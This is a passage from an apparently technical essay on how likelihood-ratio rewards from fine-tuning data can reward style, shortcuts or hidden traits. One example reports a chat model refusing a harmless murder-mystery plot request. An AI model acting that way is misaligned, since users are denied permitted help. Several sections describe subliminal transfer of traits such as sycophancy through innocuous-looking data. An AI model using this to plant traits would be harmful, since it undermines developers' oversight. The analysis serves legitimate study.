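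### Rules that work until the data change

A clue in the data does harm only if a trained model relies on it. Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets by whether their hypothesis-only classifier got each example right. In SNLI, the best of three full inference models scored 93.4% on the examples the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. The gap fits with the model relying on such clues, but the examples the classifier got wrong may also be harder for other reasons.

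McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a cleaner test, HANS. They suspected that models were predicting entailment whenever all the words of the hypothesis appeared in the premise. That rule correctly predicts that "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge", but wrongly predicts that "The actor was paid by the judge" entails it too. HANS has 30,000 premise-hypothesis pairs built from templates, and the rule or a narrower version of it is right on half of them and wrong on the other half.

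Four models that did well on MultiNLI were almost always right on the half of HANS where the rule works. On the half where it fails, they mostly scored below 10%, though guessing would have given 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 0% on sentences that swap subject and object, even though other research had shown that it can tell subjects from objects. Crowd workers found HANS harder than MultiNLI, but they scored about the same on both halves, at 75% and 77%.

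The training data explain much of this. McCoy and colleagues found that, of about 393,000 MultiNLI examples, 2,158 support the word-overlap rule and 261 contradict it. About half of those 261 have a negation only in the premise, so a model could handle them with a second crude rule. When the researchers added 30,000 HANS-style examples to the training data, most models did very well on HANS. But BERT still failed on some sentence types that were held out of the added data, so some of the improvement was specific to the added templates.

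*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) gives the usual definition of a shortcut, a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source but fails when conditions change in ways that the intended rule could handle. In the paper's example, a network learns to distinguish pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network learns the positions instead of the shapes, and its accuracy falls to chance when the positions change. Geirhos and colleagues point out that the network could not have determined from the training pictures which rule was intended. The same problem arises when the writers of demonstrations always give good answers in a particular style.

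### Copying the wrong cause

Imitation adds a difficulty because an expert's past actions leave traces in what the imitator sees. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. If the camera shows the dashboard, the brake light predicts braking almost perfectly, since it comes on when the driver brakes. The network can learn to brake only when the light is already on, so on the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian.

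They reproduced the problem in video games and simple control tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the imitator's input. In Pong, the extra information improved predictions of the expert's moves in held-out recordings, but the resulting player scored lower. In an earlier driving experiment they cite, access to the car's recent path also improved the fit to held-out demonstrations, but the car covered 145 units of distance instead of 269 and had nearly twice as many collisions. A close fit to new demonstrations is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned the demonstrators' reasons.

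More demonstrations don't always help. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026), a robotics paper, calls this family of failures "a standing hazard of imitation learning". In the case it analyses, copying an input solves the imitation problem exactly, so no amount of data would remove the shortcut.

A model can learn similar regularities from text, because fine-tuning teaches it to predict each token from the ones the demonstrator wrote before it. Suppose demonstrators write "Therefore" once they have worked out an answer. A model might learn to state an answer confidently after "Therefore", whether or not any reasoning came before it. The likelihood ratio would then reward a confident answer in a response that skipped the reasoning.

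In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) found a related shortcut in language models. They fine-tuned OLMo-2 models on facts from Wikipedia, using a different grammatical pattern for each kind of fact. When prompts kept the pattern used in training, the 13-billion-parameter model completed 93% of the facts correctly with synonyms in place of the key words. It did equally well with antonyms, although those prompts no longer made sense. When the synonym prompts used the pattern of another kind of fact, accuracy fell to 42%. The larger models did no better than the smaller ones on this test.

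Shaib and colleagues' evidence from ordinary instruction data is less convincing. On sentiment questions from FlanV2, a large instruction-tuning dataset, accuracy fell from 0.85 to 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and from 0.69 to 0.36 for GPT-4o when the template was outside the familiar set. But they counted a template as familiar only if the model had answered its exact wording correctly. Some drop is then almost guaranteed, because a model that fails on one wording will often fail on a near-synonym. They also couldn't confirm that GPT-4o had trained on FlanV2. The controlled experiment shows that fine-tuning can create such shortcuts in fairly recent models, but the size of the effect in real instruction data is still unclear. Neither experiment covers the strongest models of 2026.

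*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) offers a partial remedy when the developer already knows about the artifact. The paper fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on reviews in which any mention of a restaurant's ambiance went with a higher sentiment score, and the model came to rely on that cue. When the training prompts told the model to give such reviews a higher score, it relied on the cue much less in later tests and recovered most of the lost accuracy. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounted for the pattern, so training built less of it into the model.

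### Patterns no reader would notice

Readers can see telltale words, but Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that training data can also pass on a trait that no reader could find in it. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers then named owls as its favourite animal more often. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) confirmed the general finding in Qwen2.5-7B, though the size of the effect differed somewhat. Transfer is most reliable when teacher and student derive from the same model. Nature Asia notes that the original experiments tested only simple traits.

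The effect also occurs in ordinary prose. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Llama model told to love tigers paraphrased instructions and answers. A student model trained on the paraphrases acquired the preference, even after strict filtering for hints of it. Developers who have a model reword their demonstrations to remove the writers' style may therefore add that model's traits.

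Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, tested something very close to a likelihood-ratio reward. A neutral student wrote five continuations for each list of numbers. A judge, a second copy of the same model, scored each continuation by its log probability under a prompt expressing love for an animal, minus its log probability under a neutral prompt. The highest- and lowest-scoring continuations for each list formed a preference pair. The researchers trained one student towards the high-scoring continuations and another towards the low-scoring ones, then asked both about their favourite animals in 50 differently worded questions.

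| Target animal | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 70% | 82% |
| Lion | 96% | 96% |
| Panda | 84% | 52% |

The table gives the share of questions on which the student trained towards high scores was more likely to choose the target animal. This share would be about 50% if the preference didn't transfer, so it transferred through the score in every case but one, even though the student itself had written all the numbers without bias. A second round of supervised fine-tuning increased the gap between the two students by 42% to 65%, while a second round of DPO reduced it. When the judge chose between continuations by answering in text, the effects were weaker and often in the wrong direction. The log ratio evidently contains information that is mostly missing from the judge's stated choices.

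Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) show in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that researchers can sometimes put such a hidden trait into words. Write $s^*$ for the teacher's prompt and $p_s$ for the model's distribution over responses under a prompt $s$. The average loss of the teacher's data under $s$ is then

$$H(p_{s^*}) + \mathrm{KL}(p_{s^*} \,\|\, p_s)$$

The first term, the entropy of the teacher's responses, doesn't depend on $s$, and the second is zero when $s = s^*$. With enough unfiltered data, no prompt fits better than the one that produced the data. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the data's average log ratio against a fixed default prompt, so the search is for the prompt that best explains a likelihood-ratio reward.

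Because searching all possible prompts is impractical, Hu and colleagues first optimise a block of 128 artificial token vectors in place of the prompt. They then ask the model to repeat its instructions in words, and build up a prompt from the sentences that fit the data best. In 18 of 20 runs on number lists, the recovered prompt contained the right animal's name. It also closed about three quarters of the gap in loss between the default prompt and the true one. Most older prompt-search methods never recovered the name.

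They got similar results with preference data that nobody had written to carry a trait. They selected the 25,000 of 740,000 existing preference pairs for which a prompt demanding sycophancy most increased a model's preference for the chosen response. Training on these pairs made several unrelated models more sycophantic, and the method often recovered a prompt that described the trait. A developer could use the method to look for unintended traits in a set of demonstrations, though one short prompt will capture only the strongest of them. The recovered text can also include invented details, such as a digression about carbohydrates in a prompt about flattery.

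### Omission and wrong weighting

Most of the evidence on shortcuts comes from classifiers, and the analogy with likelihood training is imperfect. When two cues predict the same label, a classifier that has learned the easier one already predicts the label confidently. Its loss is then close to zero, so further training does little to teach it the harder cue. A model trained on likelihood, however, has to predict the cues themselves. Learning that demonstrators open with "Sure" does not reduce the loss on the tokens that state the answer, so training continues to improve the model's predictions of those tokens too.

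In the earlier formula with a separate term for habit, the ratio adds habits and intended properties together, so neither replaces the other. The contribution of each depends on how far fine-tuning changed its probability, not on how much the demonstrators cared about it. If the fine-tuned model fits the demonstrations well, the main danger is therefore that the reward gives intended properties too little weight, rather than leaving them out.

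Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, provide the closest experimental evidence. A generative classifier learns what the inputs in each class look like, then assigns a new input to the class that makes it more probable. With two equally common classes, this means checking the sign of a log likelihood ratio. They trained the same architecture as an ordinary classifier and as a generative one to detect toxic online comments. Worst-subgroup accuracy was 35.7% for the ordinary classifier and 61.4% for the generative one, although the generative one's overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8% against 91.4%. The training signal from typical examples soon vanished in the ordinary classifier but persisted in the generative one, which supports the account above.

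The generative classifier also has to weight the features well, and here their result is less reassuring for rewards. Suppose that a feature has mean $m_1$ in one class and $m_0$ in the other, with the same variance $\sigma^2$ in both, and follows a normal distribution. Its contribution to the log ratio is

$$\frac{m_1 - m_0}{\sigma^2}\left(x - \frac{m_1 + m_0}{2}\right)$$

A feature with a small variance gets a large weight. In the simulations of Li, Kumar and Pathak, the intended feature has means of 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 0.15, and a misleading cue agrees with the class 90% of the time. By this formula, a typical value of the intended feature contributes about 89 to the true log ratio, while the cue contributes only $\log 9$, or 2.2. Their generative classifier almost ignored the cue after as few as 16 examples. Raising the standard deviation to 0.6 reduces the intended feature's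 typical contribution to about 5.6, and at that setting the generative classifier did worse than the ordinary one.

The two classes in a likelihood-ratio reward are the tuned model and the reference model, and a writing habit may well distinguish them more consistently than correctness does. People can open every answer the same way much more easily than they can get every answer right. The weighting that protected the generative classifier would then favour the habit, and more demonstrations from the same writers would only make the estimate of that habit more precise.

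Omission becomes a risk again when data or training is limited. In the closing-phrase example, learning the phrase reduces the average loss per response by 2.63, while learning to be right more often reduces it by only 0.23. If the improvement in accuracy applied to one question in a hundred, it would reduce the average loss by only 0.0023. A thousand demonstrations would then contain about 800 uses of the phrase and ten of the relevant questions. A short training run, or a model with few adjustable parameters, could easily learn the phrase and miss the improvement in accuracy. Geirhos and colleagues add that the usual training algorithms favour simple patterns, and that large learning rates favour patterns shared across many examples, such as a stock phrase.

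Training only some of a model's parameters can also keep it from learning an artifact. Hu and colleagues found that Llama 3 students barely picked up the teacher's preference for a favourite animal under the standard method, which trains a small set of added weights, even though the number lists contained enough information to recover it. The preference appeared when the researchers trained only the model's table of token vectors, or added 16 arbitrary tokens to its prompt. The ratio's omissions therefore depend partly on which parameters the developer trains.

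Even a large, well-trained model can use the prompt in a way that misses the intended property. Fine-tuning trains it to predict the whole response but not the prompt, so it can rely on any cue in the prompt that predicts the response well enough. Li, Kumar and Pathak make the same point about language models, which answer questions by predicting the answer from the context, as an ordinary classifier does. The grammatical shortcuts in OLMo-2 are examples of this.

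A reward that omits a property needs a different remedy from one that gives it too little weight. If damaging the substance of a response leaves the reward unchanged, and the reference model hadn't already ruled out the error, the tuned model may never have learned that property. Demonstrations of the neglected cases may then help, as the added examples did for HANS. If the reward falls, but by less than after a harmless change of style, it includes the property but gives it too little weight. The developer then needs writers with different habits, or a reference model that shares the existing writers' habits.

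## Where fine-tuning changes a model's word choices

How much a likelihood ratio rewards a habit or a goal depends on how much fine-tuning changed its probability. Several research groups have looked for these changes by running a tuned model and its base model on the same text and comparing their predictions for each token. In early chat models, the tokens that changed most often were words like "Thank", "However" and "sorry", which suggests that fine-tuning mainly teaches style. Later studies suggest that this explanation is too simple, especially for models trained to reason.

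### Shifted and unshifted tokens

The superficial alignment hypothesis is the idea that fine-tuning is mostly about style. It comes from LIMA, a 2023 paper that turned a 65-billion-parameter base model into a good assistant with only 1,000 demonstrations. LIMA suggested that the base model already had the knowledge, and that fine-tuning mainly taught it which format to use with users.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues tested this more directly in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023). They gave a tuned model 1,000 prompts and had it write each response by always choosing its most probable token. For each token in a response, they gave the base model the prompt and the preceding tokens, and checked how highly it ranked the tuned model's choice. They called the position unshifted if the base model ranked that token first, marginal if second or third, and shifted if lower.

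| Base model | Tuned model | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | 77.7% | 14.5% | 7.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | 82.4% | 12.8% | 4.8% |
| Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 82.2% | 12.5% | 5.2% |

Vicuna and Mistral-7B-Instruct had only supervised fine-tuning, while Llama-2-7B-chat also had training on human preferences. In one example, about the smallest breed of dog, the answer "Chihuahua" and most of the facts about the breed were at unshifted positions. Lin and colleagues list frequently shifted tokens, which include greetings, connecting words such as "However", words that introduce a list, and refusals such as "sorry" and "cannot". The marker that ends a response is on the lists for all three models. Shifts were more common early in a response. After the first few tokens, the tuned model's choice was on average among the base model's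 top five.

The claim that the shifts are stylistic relies heavily on these lists, which favour style. "However" can recur in hundreds of responses, but "Chihuahua" fits very few, so a thousand content words that each shifted once wouldn't appear on a list of common tokens. The base model is also given everything the tuned model has already written, and from an opening like "Thank you for asking! The", it can often complete a good answer by itself. This comparison is right for a token's log ratio, which is also computed with the same preceding text for both models, but it doesn't show how the base model would have answered from the start.

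Fine-tuning can also change which facts a response includes. Lake, Choi and Durrett found in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that tuned models leave out irrelevant and unhelpful material and write longer responses that combine information from several of the base model's responses. A token count could easily miss this, because the base model may rank each fact highly once the response has started to discuss it. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that coding, mathematics and interactive agents may still need fine-tuning.

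### Nudging a base model

If a tuned model differs from its base model at only a few positions, changing the base model's choices there should be enough to make it behave like the tuned one. *NUDGING* (Fei, Razeghi and Singh, 2024) tests this. The base model writes until the probability of its top choice falls below a threshold, usually 0.3 or 0.4. A small tuned model then supplies one word, and the base model continues. The small model writes about 10% of the tokens.

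This works because base models tend to be uncertain where tuned models disagree with them. On school maths problems, Llama-2-70B gave its top choice a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these included over 80% of the positions where the tuned model disagreed with it.

In one problem, 39 girls and 4 boys try out for a basketball team and 26 get called back. Asked how many were rejected, the base model Llama-2-70B immediately gave the wrong answer, 21. When a smaller chat model supplied the words "Sure, I'd" and later "So, let's", Llama-2-70B worked through the steps and correctly answered 17. Such nudges from a 7-billion-parameter chat model raised Llama-2-70B's average across 11 benchmarks from 33.8% to 57.9%. The small chat model averaged 42.5% on its own, and the tuned version of the large model averaged 56.7%. Nudged models also did about as well as tuned ones on open-ended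 and safety-related prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

Some of the gain comes from getting the base model to answer the question. Gemma-2-27B averaged 12.4% without help, compared with 55.7% for a tuned Gemma model with 2 billion parameters. The small model also supplies tokens whenever the base model is uncertain, including about content. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few tokens matter a great deal, but weaker evidence that those tokens are purely stylistic.

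*LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) used the same technique to study the branching factor, which is roughly the number of next tokens a model is choosing between. Tuned models have a lower branching factor than base models. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct nudged the base version of Llama-3-70B, a few stylistic words lowered the large model's branching factor to the level typical of tuned models. This test doesn't show which stage of fine-tuning normally causes this reduction, and a reward learned from demonstrations reflects only the supervised stage.

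In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, a dissertation that includes this work, Yang (2026) adds that some narrowing occurs without fine-tuning. In both base and tuned models, the branching factor jumped when random tokens replaced the start of a response, then fell again as the model kept writing.

These results suggest that the opening of a response can contribute most of its likelihood-ratio reward. Once "So, let's" has made the base model behave like the tuned one, the two models give later tokens similar probabilities, so the log ratios of those tokens are close to zero. The opening's high score might be justified, since a token's log ratio can include the value of what usually follows it, but then the reward should fall if the solution goes wrong. If the two models behave identically after the opening, the reward comes entirely from the opening words, and a later error doesn't lower it.

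### Imitating ChatGPT

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed that a model can match another model's style while being much less accurate. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models, with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the imitation models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 new prompts, and rated about 70% of them as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

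The imitation of style was very good. The last column below compares two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt, which gives a rough upper limit on similarity.

| Similarity to a ChatGPT response | LLaMA before tuning | After 150 million tokens | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 81% | 83% |
| Adds a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation in length | −0.11 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
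| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 98% | 98% |

Factual accuracy fell on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, from 20% to 15% for the 13-billion-parameter model and from 17% to 10% for the 7-billion-parameter model. ChatGPT scored 31%. When asked to compare two reinforcement learning methods, ChatGPT and the imitation model both wrote an overview, a list and a summary, but ChatGPT's answer was mostly correct and the imitation model's was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues conclude that crowd workers without expert knowledge or much time can miss such errors. GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers' ratings.

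The larger model did much better with targeted demonstrations, scoring 27% after training on about 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT had written to resemble Natural Questions. Some of this gain may come from format, because the training answers were only a few words long and the benchmark counts only exact matches. Exact-match scoring may also have penalised the wordier models, so these scores don't cleanly separate what a model knows from how it answers.

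The figures still give a rough idea of what a likelihood-ratio reward from the broad imitation data would favour. If we treat the percentages as probabilities under the two models, the log ratio is $\log(0.81/0.13) \approx 1.83$ for using a list where ChatGPT would have used one, and −1.52 for not using one. It is $\log(0.15/0.20) \approx -0.29$ for a correct answer and 0.06 for a wrong one. The reward would strongly favour lists and slightly favour errors.

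Imitation can transfer real skill when the demonstrations show the relevant reasoning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B on a larger model's maths solutions, keeping only those with correct answers. Training on the larger model's full reasoning raised accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition exam, from 13% to 52%. Training on solutions the larger model wrote without extended thinking raised it to only 16%.

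But the model that learned to reason from demonstrations got much worse at conversation, common sense, instruction-following and detecting false statements. Its average on four tests of these skills fell from 45.7% to 21.1%. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, with a reward for correct answers, raised that average to 53.2% and the AIME score to 55.7%. A likelihood ratio from these demonstrations could therefore be useful for maths but a bad guide to ordinary conversation.

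### Changes in reasoning models

Huan and colleagues also compared which tokens changed. Reinforcement learning mainly shifted logical words such as "But" and "So", whereas supervised fine-tuning shifted many kinds of token, including many irrelevant to the task. *The Imitation Game* (2026), which applies Lin and colleagues' ranking method to reasoning and maths problems, likewise reports larger changes from supervised fine-tuning than from reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning left 78.9% of positions unshifted and shifted 5.5%. The shifted share is almost the same as for Mistral's chat model, so a small share doesn't imply that a model has learned only style.

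Li, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *What makes Reasoning Models Different?*, found a different pattern over the length of a response. They had a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model solve problems and checked how often smaller models would have chosen the same tokens. Disagreement with models not trained to reason fell to about 20% of positions early in the response, then rose to about 30%. Disagreement between an ordinary chat model and its base model fell and stayed low. A small reasoning model agreed with the large one throughout, which suggests that size was not the main cause, though the two had similar training data.

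The disagreements clustered at the start of sentences, in words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". Li, Yang and colleagues call these words stylistic but conclude that reasoning is less superficial than instruction-following. "Wait" often introduces a check of an earlier step, so it could reasonably count as part of the method. The researchers also had the reasoning model start sentences and a smaller model take over once their predictions matched for several tokens in a row. This kept 86% to 100% of the reasoning model's performance. But the reasoning model kept writing until the predictions matched, so it sometimes supplied much more than the opening words.

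In *Sparse but Critical*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether the changed tokens affect correctness. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on maths. The trained and base models had nearly identical next-token probabilities at more than 83% of positions for one version and 98% for the other. The researchers then swapped tokens between the models at positions where the probabilities differed.

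| Swap on AIME 2024 | Share of tokens changed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trained model's tokens into base model's text | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| Base model's tokens into first trained model's text | 5% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Second trained model's tokens into base model's text | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| Base model's tokens into second trained model's text | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

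The tokens that changed most included function words and reasoning words, while numbers and operators changed little. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader but led to different solutions. The word itself was a poor predictor of a large change. For example, "the" was among the most common tokens at positions with large changes, but the two models almost agreed in most of its uses.

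The ranking method of Lin and colleagues would count most of these changes as unshifted or marginal, because over 80% of the trained models' top choices were already among the base model's top three, even where the two models differed substantially. Supervised fine-tuning changed more positions than reinforcement learning did, and more often promoted tokens that had low probability under the base model. Meng and colleagues ran the swaps only with models trained by reinforcement learning, so it's unclear how many of the changes from supervised fine-tuning affect correctness.

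### From changed tokens to a reward

The tuned model's average reward on its own responses is its KL divergence from the base model. Meng and colleagues prove that this divergence is the sum of the average divergences at each position, so measuring it along a response shows roughly where this reward comes from. Lin and colleagues found that the divergence was highest at the start of a response and then fell.

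A few shifted positions can account for most of a response's total reward. The base model ranks at least three other tokens above a shifted token, so it gives the shifted token a probability of at most one quarter. If the tuned model gives that token a probability of 0.9, the log ratio is at least 1.28, and it is 3.40 if the base model's probability was 0.03. If log ratios averaged 3 at shifted positions, 0.7 at marginal ones and 0.05 at unshifted ones, a 100-token response with Llama-2-7B-chat's shares of each would have a reward of about 37. Over 60% of that reward would come from the 7.8% of tokens that shifted.

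But a shared opening doesn't affect how the reward ranks two responses, as the example of Paris and Lyon showed. Suppose two answers about the smallest dog both begin with "Thank you for asking!" and differ only in the breed. If fine-tuning raised the probability of "Chihuahua" from 0.70 to 0.90 and cut that of "Beagle" from 0.06 to 0.01, their log ratios are 0.25 and −1.79. The correct answer scores 2.04 higher because of a position that the ranking method classifies as unshifted. The method records only the tokens that the tuned model chose, so it misses the penalty on "Beagle", which can be found only by scoring the alternatives too.

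If only one of the answers has the polite opening, the opening could easily outweigh the choice of breed, as "Sure" did in the earlier example. So the effect of style on the ranking depends on how much the compared responses differ in style, which the share of shifted tokens doesn't measure.

A token that looks stylistic can also reflect what the demonstrators intended. Lin and colleagues count refusals and safety disclaimers as style, but opening with "Sure" rather than "I'm sorry" may affect whether a response helps someone do harm. Gudibande and colleagues found that training on more imitation data made their models less toxic, because the models learned to decline requests as ChatGPT did. A developer who wanted that behaviour would be right to reward the opening words of a refusal.

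The same words can also appear where no refusal is needed. Llama-2-70B-chat refused to suggest a plot twist for a murder mystery on the grounds that such stories might cause harm. A reward that favours "I cannot" on every prompt that mentions murder tracks the wording of refusals rather than the reason for them. A developer could check for this by comparing a refusal's log ratio on dangerous requests with its log ratio on harmless requests that use similar words. A list of shifted tokens pooled over all prompts can't show this difference.

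## Reading the reward directly

In the smallest-dog example, finding the penalty on "Beagle" required scoring a word that the tuned model didn't write. When the answer is a single token, a researcher can score every alternative. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) introduced this method, exhaustive token search, for explicit reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those built on Gemma.

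Christian and colleagues applied the search to likelihood ratios in 2026. The search takes much less computation with likelihood ratios because a language model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens at once, while an explicit reward model has to process each candidate answer separately.

### Tokens that neither model would write

Most of the vocabulary makes no sense as an answer to this question, since it includes fragments of code, whitespace and pieces of words in many languages. To keep such tokens from dominating the ranking, Christian and colleagues use the weighting mentioned earlier. If $p$ is a token's probability under the first model and $q$ its probability under the second, the mixture-weighted log ratio is

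$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p)$$

The table applies this to four answers with invented probabilities.

| Answer | First model ($p$) | Second model ($q$) | Log ratio | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hope | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 | 0.347 |
| Music | 0.30 | 0.10 | −1.10 | −0.220 |
| Revenge | 0.001 | 0.00001 | −4.61 | −0.002 |
| Fragment of code | one in a billion | one in a million | 6.91 | 0.000003 |

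The raw log ratio ranks the fragment of code as the best answer by a wide margin. The weighting moves "Hope" to the top, which much better describes how the two models differ in practice.

But the weighted score differs from the reward. "Revenge" has become a hundred times less likely, which may be what the demonstrators wanted, yet its weighted score is almost zero. Serious errors are often rare in both models, so a researcher who damages a response to see whether the reward falls should use the raw log ratio.

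The fragment of code also matters if a developer trains on the reward. By the amplification formula given earlier, the optimal model would give the fragment in about 0.05% of answers with a KL weight of 1, and in almost all of them with a weight of 0.25. A real training run might never sample such a token, and so never reinforce it, but the weighted list does not show the problem.

### Ten planted words

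To choose between scores, Christian and colleagues trained a model to have a known preference and checked which scores would reveal it. They took ten words associated with authority from a dictionary of moral vocabulary: respect, authority, tradition, honor, obedience, permission, hierarchy, leadership, duty and compliance. They paired each word with 36 versions of the "greatest thing" question, then trained the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 2B on these 360 demonstrations for 50 passes. The trained model answered all nine held-out versions of the question with one of the ten words.

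They then ranked the vocabulary by eight different scores. The last column shows whether the ten planted words filled the top ten places.

| Score | Formula | Found all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Log ratio | $\log q - \log p$ | No |
| Log ratio, with log probabilities below −20 raised to −20 | $\max(\log q, -20) - \max(\log p, -20)$ | No |
| The same with a floor of −10 | $\max(\log q, -10) - \max(\log p, -10)$ | Yes |
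| Weighted by the original model | $p\,(\log q - \log p)$ | No |
| Weighted by the tuned model | $q\,(\log q - \log p)$ | Yes |
| Weighted by the average | $\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)(\log q - \log p)$ | Yes |
| Weighted by the geometric mean | $\sqrt{pq}\,(\log q - \log p)$ | No |
| Jensen–Shannon score, with $m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}\left(q \log \tfrac{q}{m} - p \log \tfrac{p}{m}\right)$ | Yes |

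The failures probably have fairly simple explanations. The raw log ratio lets in junk tokens, and a floor of −20 is too low to keep them out. Weighting by the original model or by the geometric mean gives little weight to a word that the original model almost never used, however common it has become.

These results are for prompts with the same chat formatting as the training data. Without that formatting, the scores weighted by the tuned model and by the average did equally well, although Christian and colleagues describe the average-weighted score in their main text as better than all the others. They preferred it because swapping the two models simply reverses its ranking. The score weighted by the tuned model has the advantage that, for one-token answers, it is each token's contribution to the average reward of the tuned model's own answers.

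The experiment is a useful check that the method can detect a known change, but this change was very easy to detect. Listing the tuned model's most probable answers, without a reference model, would probably have revealed the ten words too.

It also can't separate intent from style, because the planted words were all the demonstrations had in common. Of the ten categories in the moral dictionary, only the one containing the planted words had an average score different from zero. But that average includes the planted words, so it doesn't show whether the model also favoured untrained words such as "discipline", as a demonstrator who valued authority might want.

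A harder test would add a habit to the demonstrations, such as putting every answer in bold. The first token would then always be the pair of asterisks that opens bold type, and its probability might rise from 0.05 to 0.99, for a weighted score of 1.55. The ten words would all come after the asterisks, so a search over the first token would find the formatting and miss the preference for authority.

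### "Freedom", "Love" and bold type

Christian and colleagues then used the weighted score to compare Llama 3.2 3B with three sizes of Gemma 2, all instruction-tuned. They treated Gemma as the starting model, so a positive score means Llama favours the token.

| Token | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.504 | 0.830 | 1.294 |
| That | 0.295 | 0.205 | 0.322 |
| Love | −0.386 | −0.620 | −0.644 |
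| Bold marker | −0.506 | −0.007 | −0.001 |

The first column gives the scores behind the earlier ranking, where "Love" and the bold marker were the two lowest of 85,517 tokens. These two scores may not be independent. If Gemma often writes its answer as "Love" in bold, the marker's score partly reflects Gemma's tendency to answer "Love".

"That" comes second in every comparison, perhaps because Llama sometimes opens with a remark such as "That's a difficult question". "Un" always comes third. It could be the start of "Unity" or several other words, and a one-token search doesn't show which.

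The larger Gemma models help separate the value from the habit. The bold marker's score shrinks to almost zero, while the contrast between "Freedom" and "Love" grows. Christian and colleagues found "Freedom" above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models they tried. Repeating a comparison with several reference models is therefore an easy way to find habits that belong to only one reference model.

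It also shows how much the choice of reference model affects the scores. Llama is the same model in all three columns, so the score for "Freedom" rises only because the larger Gemma models give the word less probability. Different probabilities can also produce the same score. For example, a score of 0.504 could result from an increase from 9% to 50% or from 1.2% to 30%.

Reversing the question gives better evidence that the difference concerns meaning. Christian and colleagues compared how the models rank words about achievement, such as "success", and words about relationships, such as "friends". When the prompt asked for the best thing, Llama ranked achievement words higher than Gemma did, and relationship words lower. When the prompt asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed. A model that simply used some words more often would have ranked them higher in both cases.

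The same check was less reassuring for authority, loyalty and sanctity. In ten explicit reward models built on Llama or Gemma, the differences in how the models ranked words about these values had the same direction for both questions. This would be expected if the models favour certain words regardless of what the prompt asks.

Christian and colleagues report likelihood ratios between a model and its own earlier version only for the planted-word experiment. Their other ratios compare two separate families of models.

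In the 2025 paper, Christian, Kirk and colleagues came closer to a before-and-after comparison by ranking the most probable answers of several Gemma models with and without instruction tuning. In the first-generation Gemma 2B, "Love" was 14th before tuning and third after it. The bold marker went from outside the top 20 to second. Tuning therefore seems to have promoted both a plausible answer and a formatting habit. However, the researchers gave the base model a plain-text prompt and the tuned model a chat-formatted one, which could explain part of the change.

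*Diff Mining* (2026), a later method, looks for changes across a whole collection of text instead of one question. It subtracts the original model's logits from the tuned model's. The result differs from subtracting log probabilities by the same amount for every token at a given position, so the tokens' ranking there is unchanged. The paper matches the top tokens to biases that researchers had deliberately planted, including a dislike of semicolons in JavaScript and a preference for reassuring the user. Some of these biases are purely stylistic, so finding them shows that a probe can detect what training encouraged even when it is only a matter of style.

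### One wrong digit

The altered pay calculation in *Beyond Imitation* is closer to how a developer would use the reward, because the reward is applied to a full response. Li, Vu and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B and displayed each token's reward as a shade of red. The reward fell at the wrong digit in the multiplier 2.2 and changed little elsewhere. They report that the wrong final answer also scored lower than the right one.

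This result is expected if the reward tracks correctness, but it could also have a simpler explanation. In the altered solution, the sentence before the error still gives the worker's pay as 1.2 times the regular rate. The wrong digit contradicts that sentence, so a model that had only become better at copying numbers from nearby text would penalise it too. Changing both mentions to 2.2 would be a better test, because then only the question would contradict the solution.

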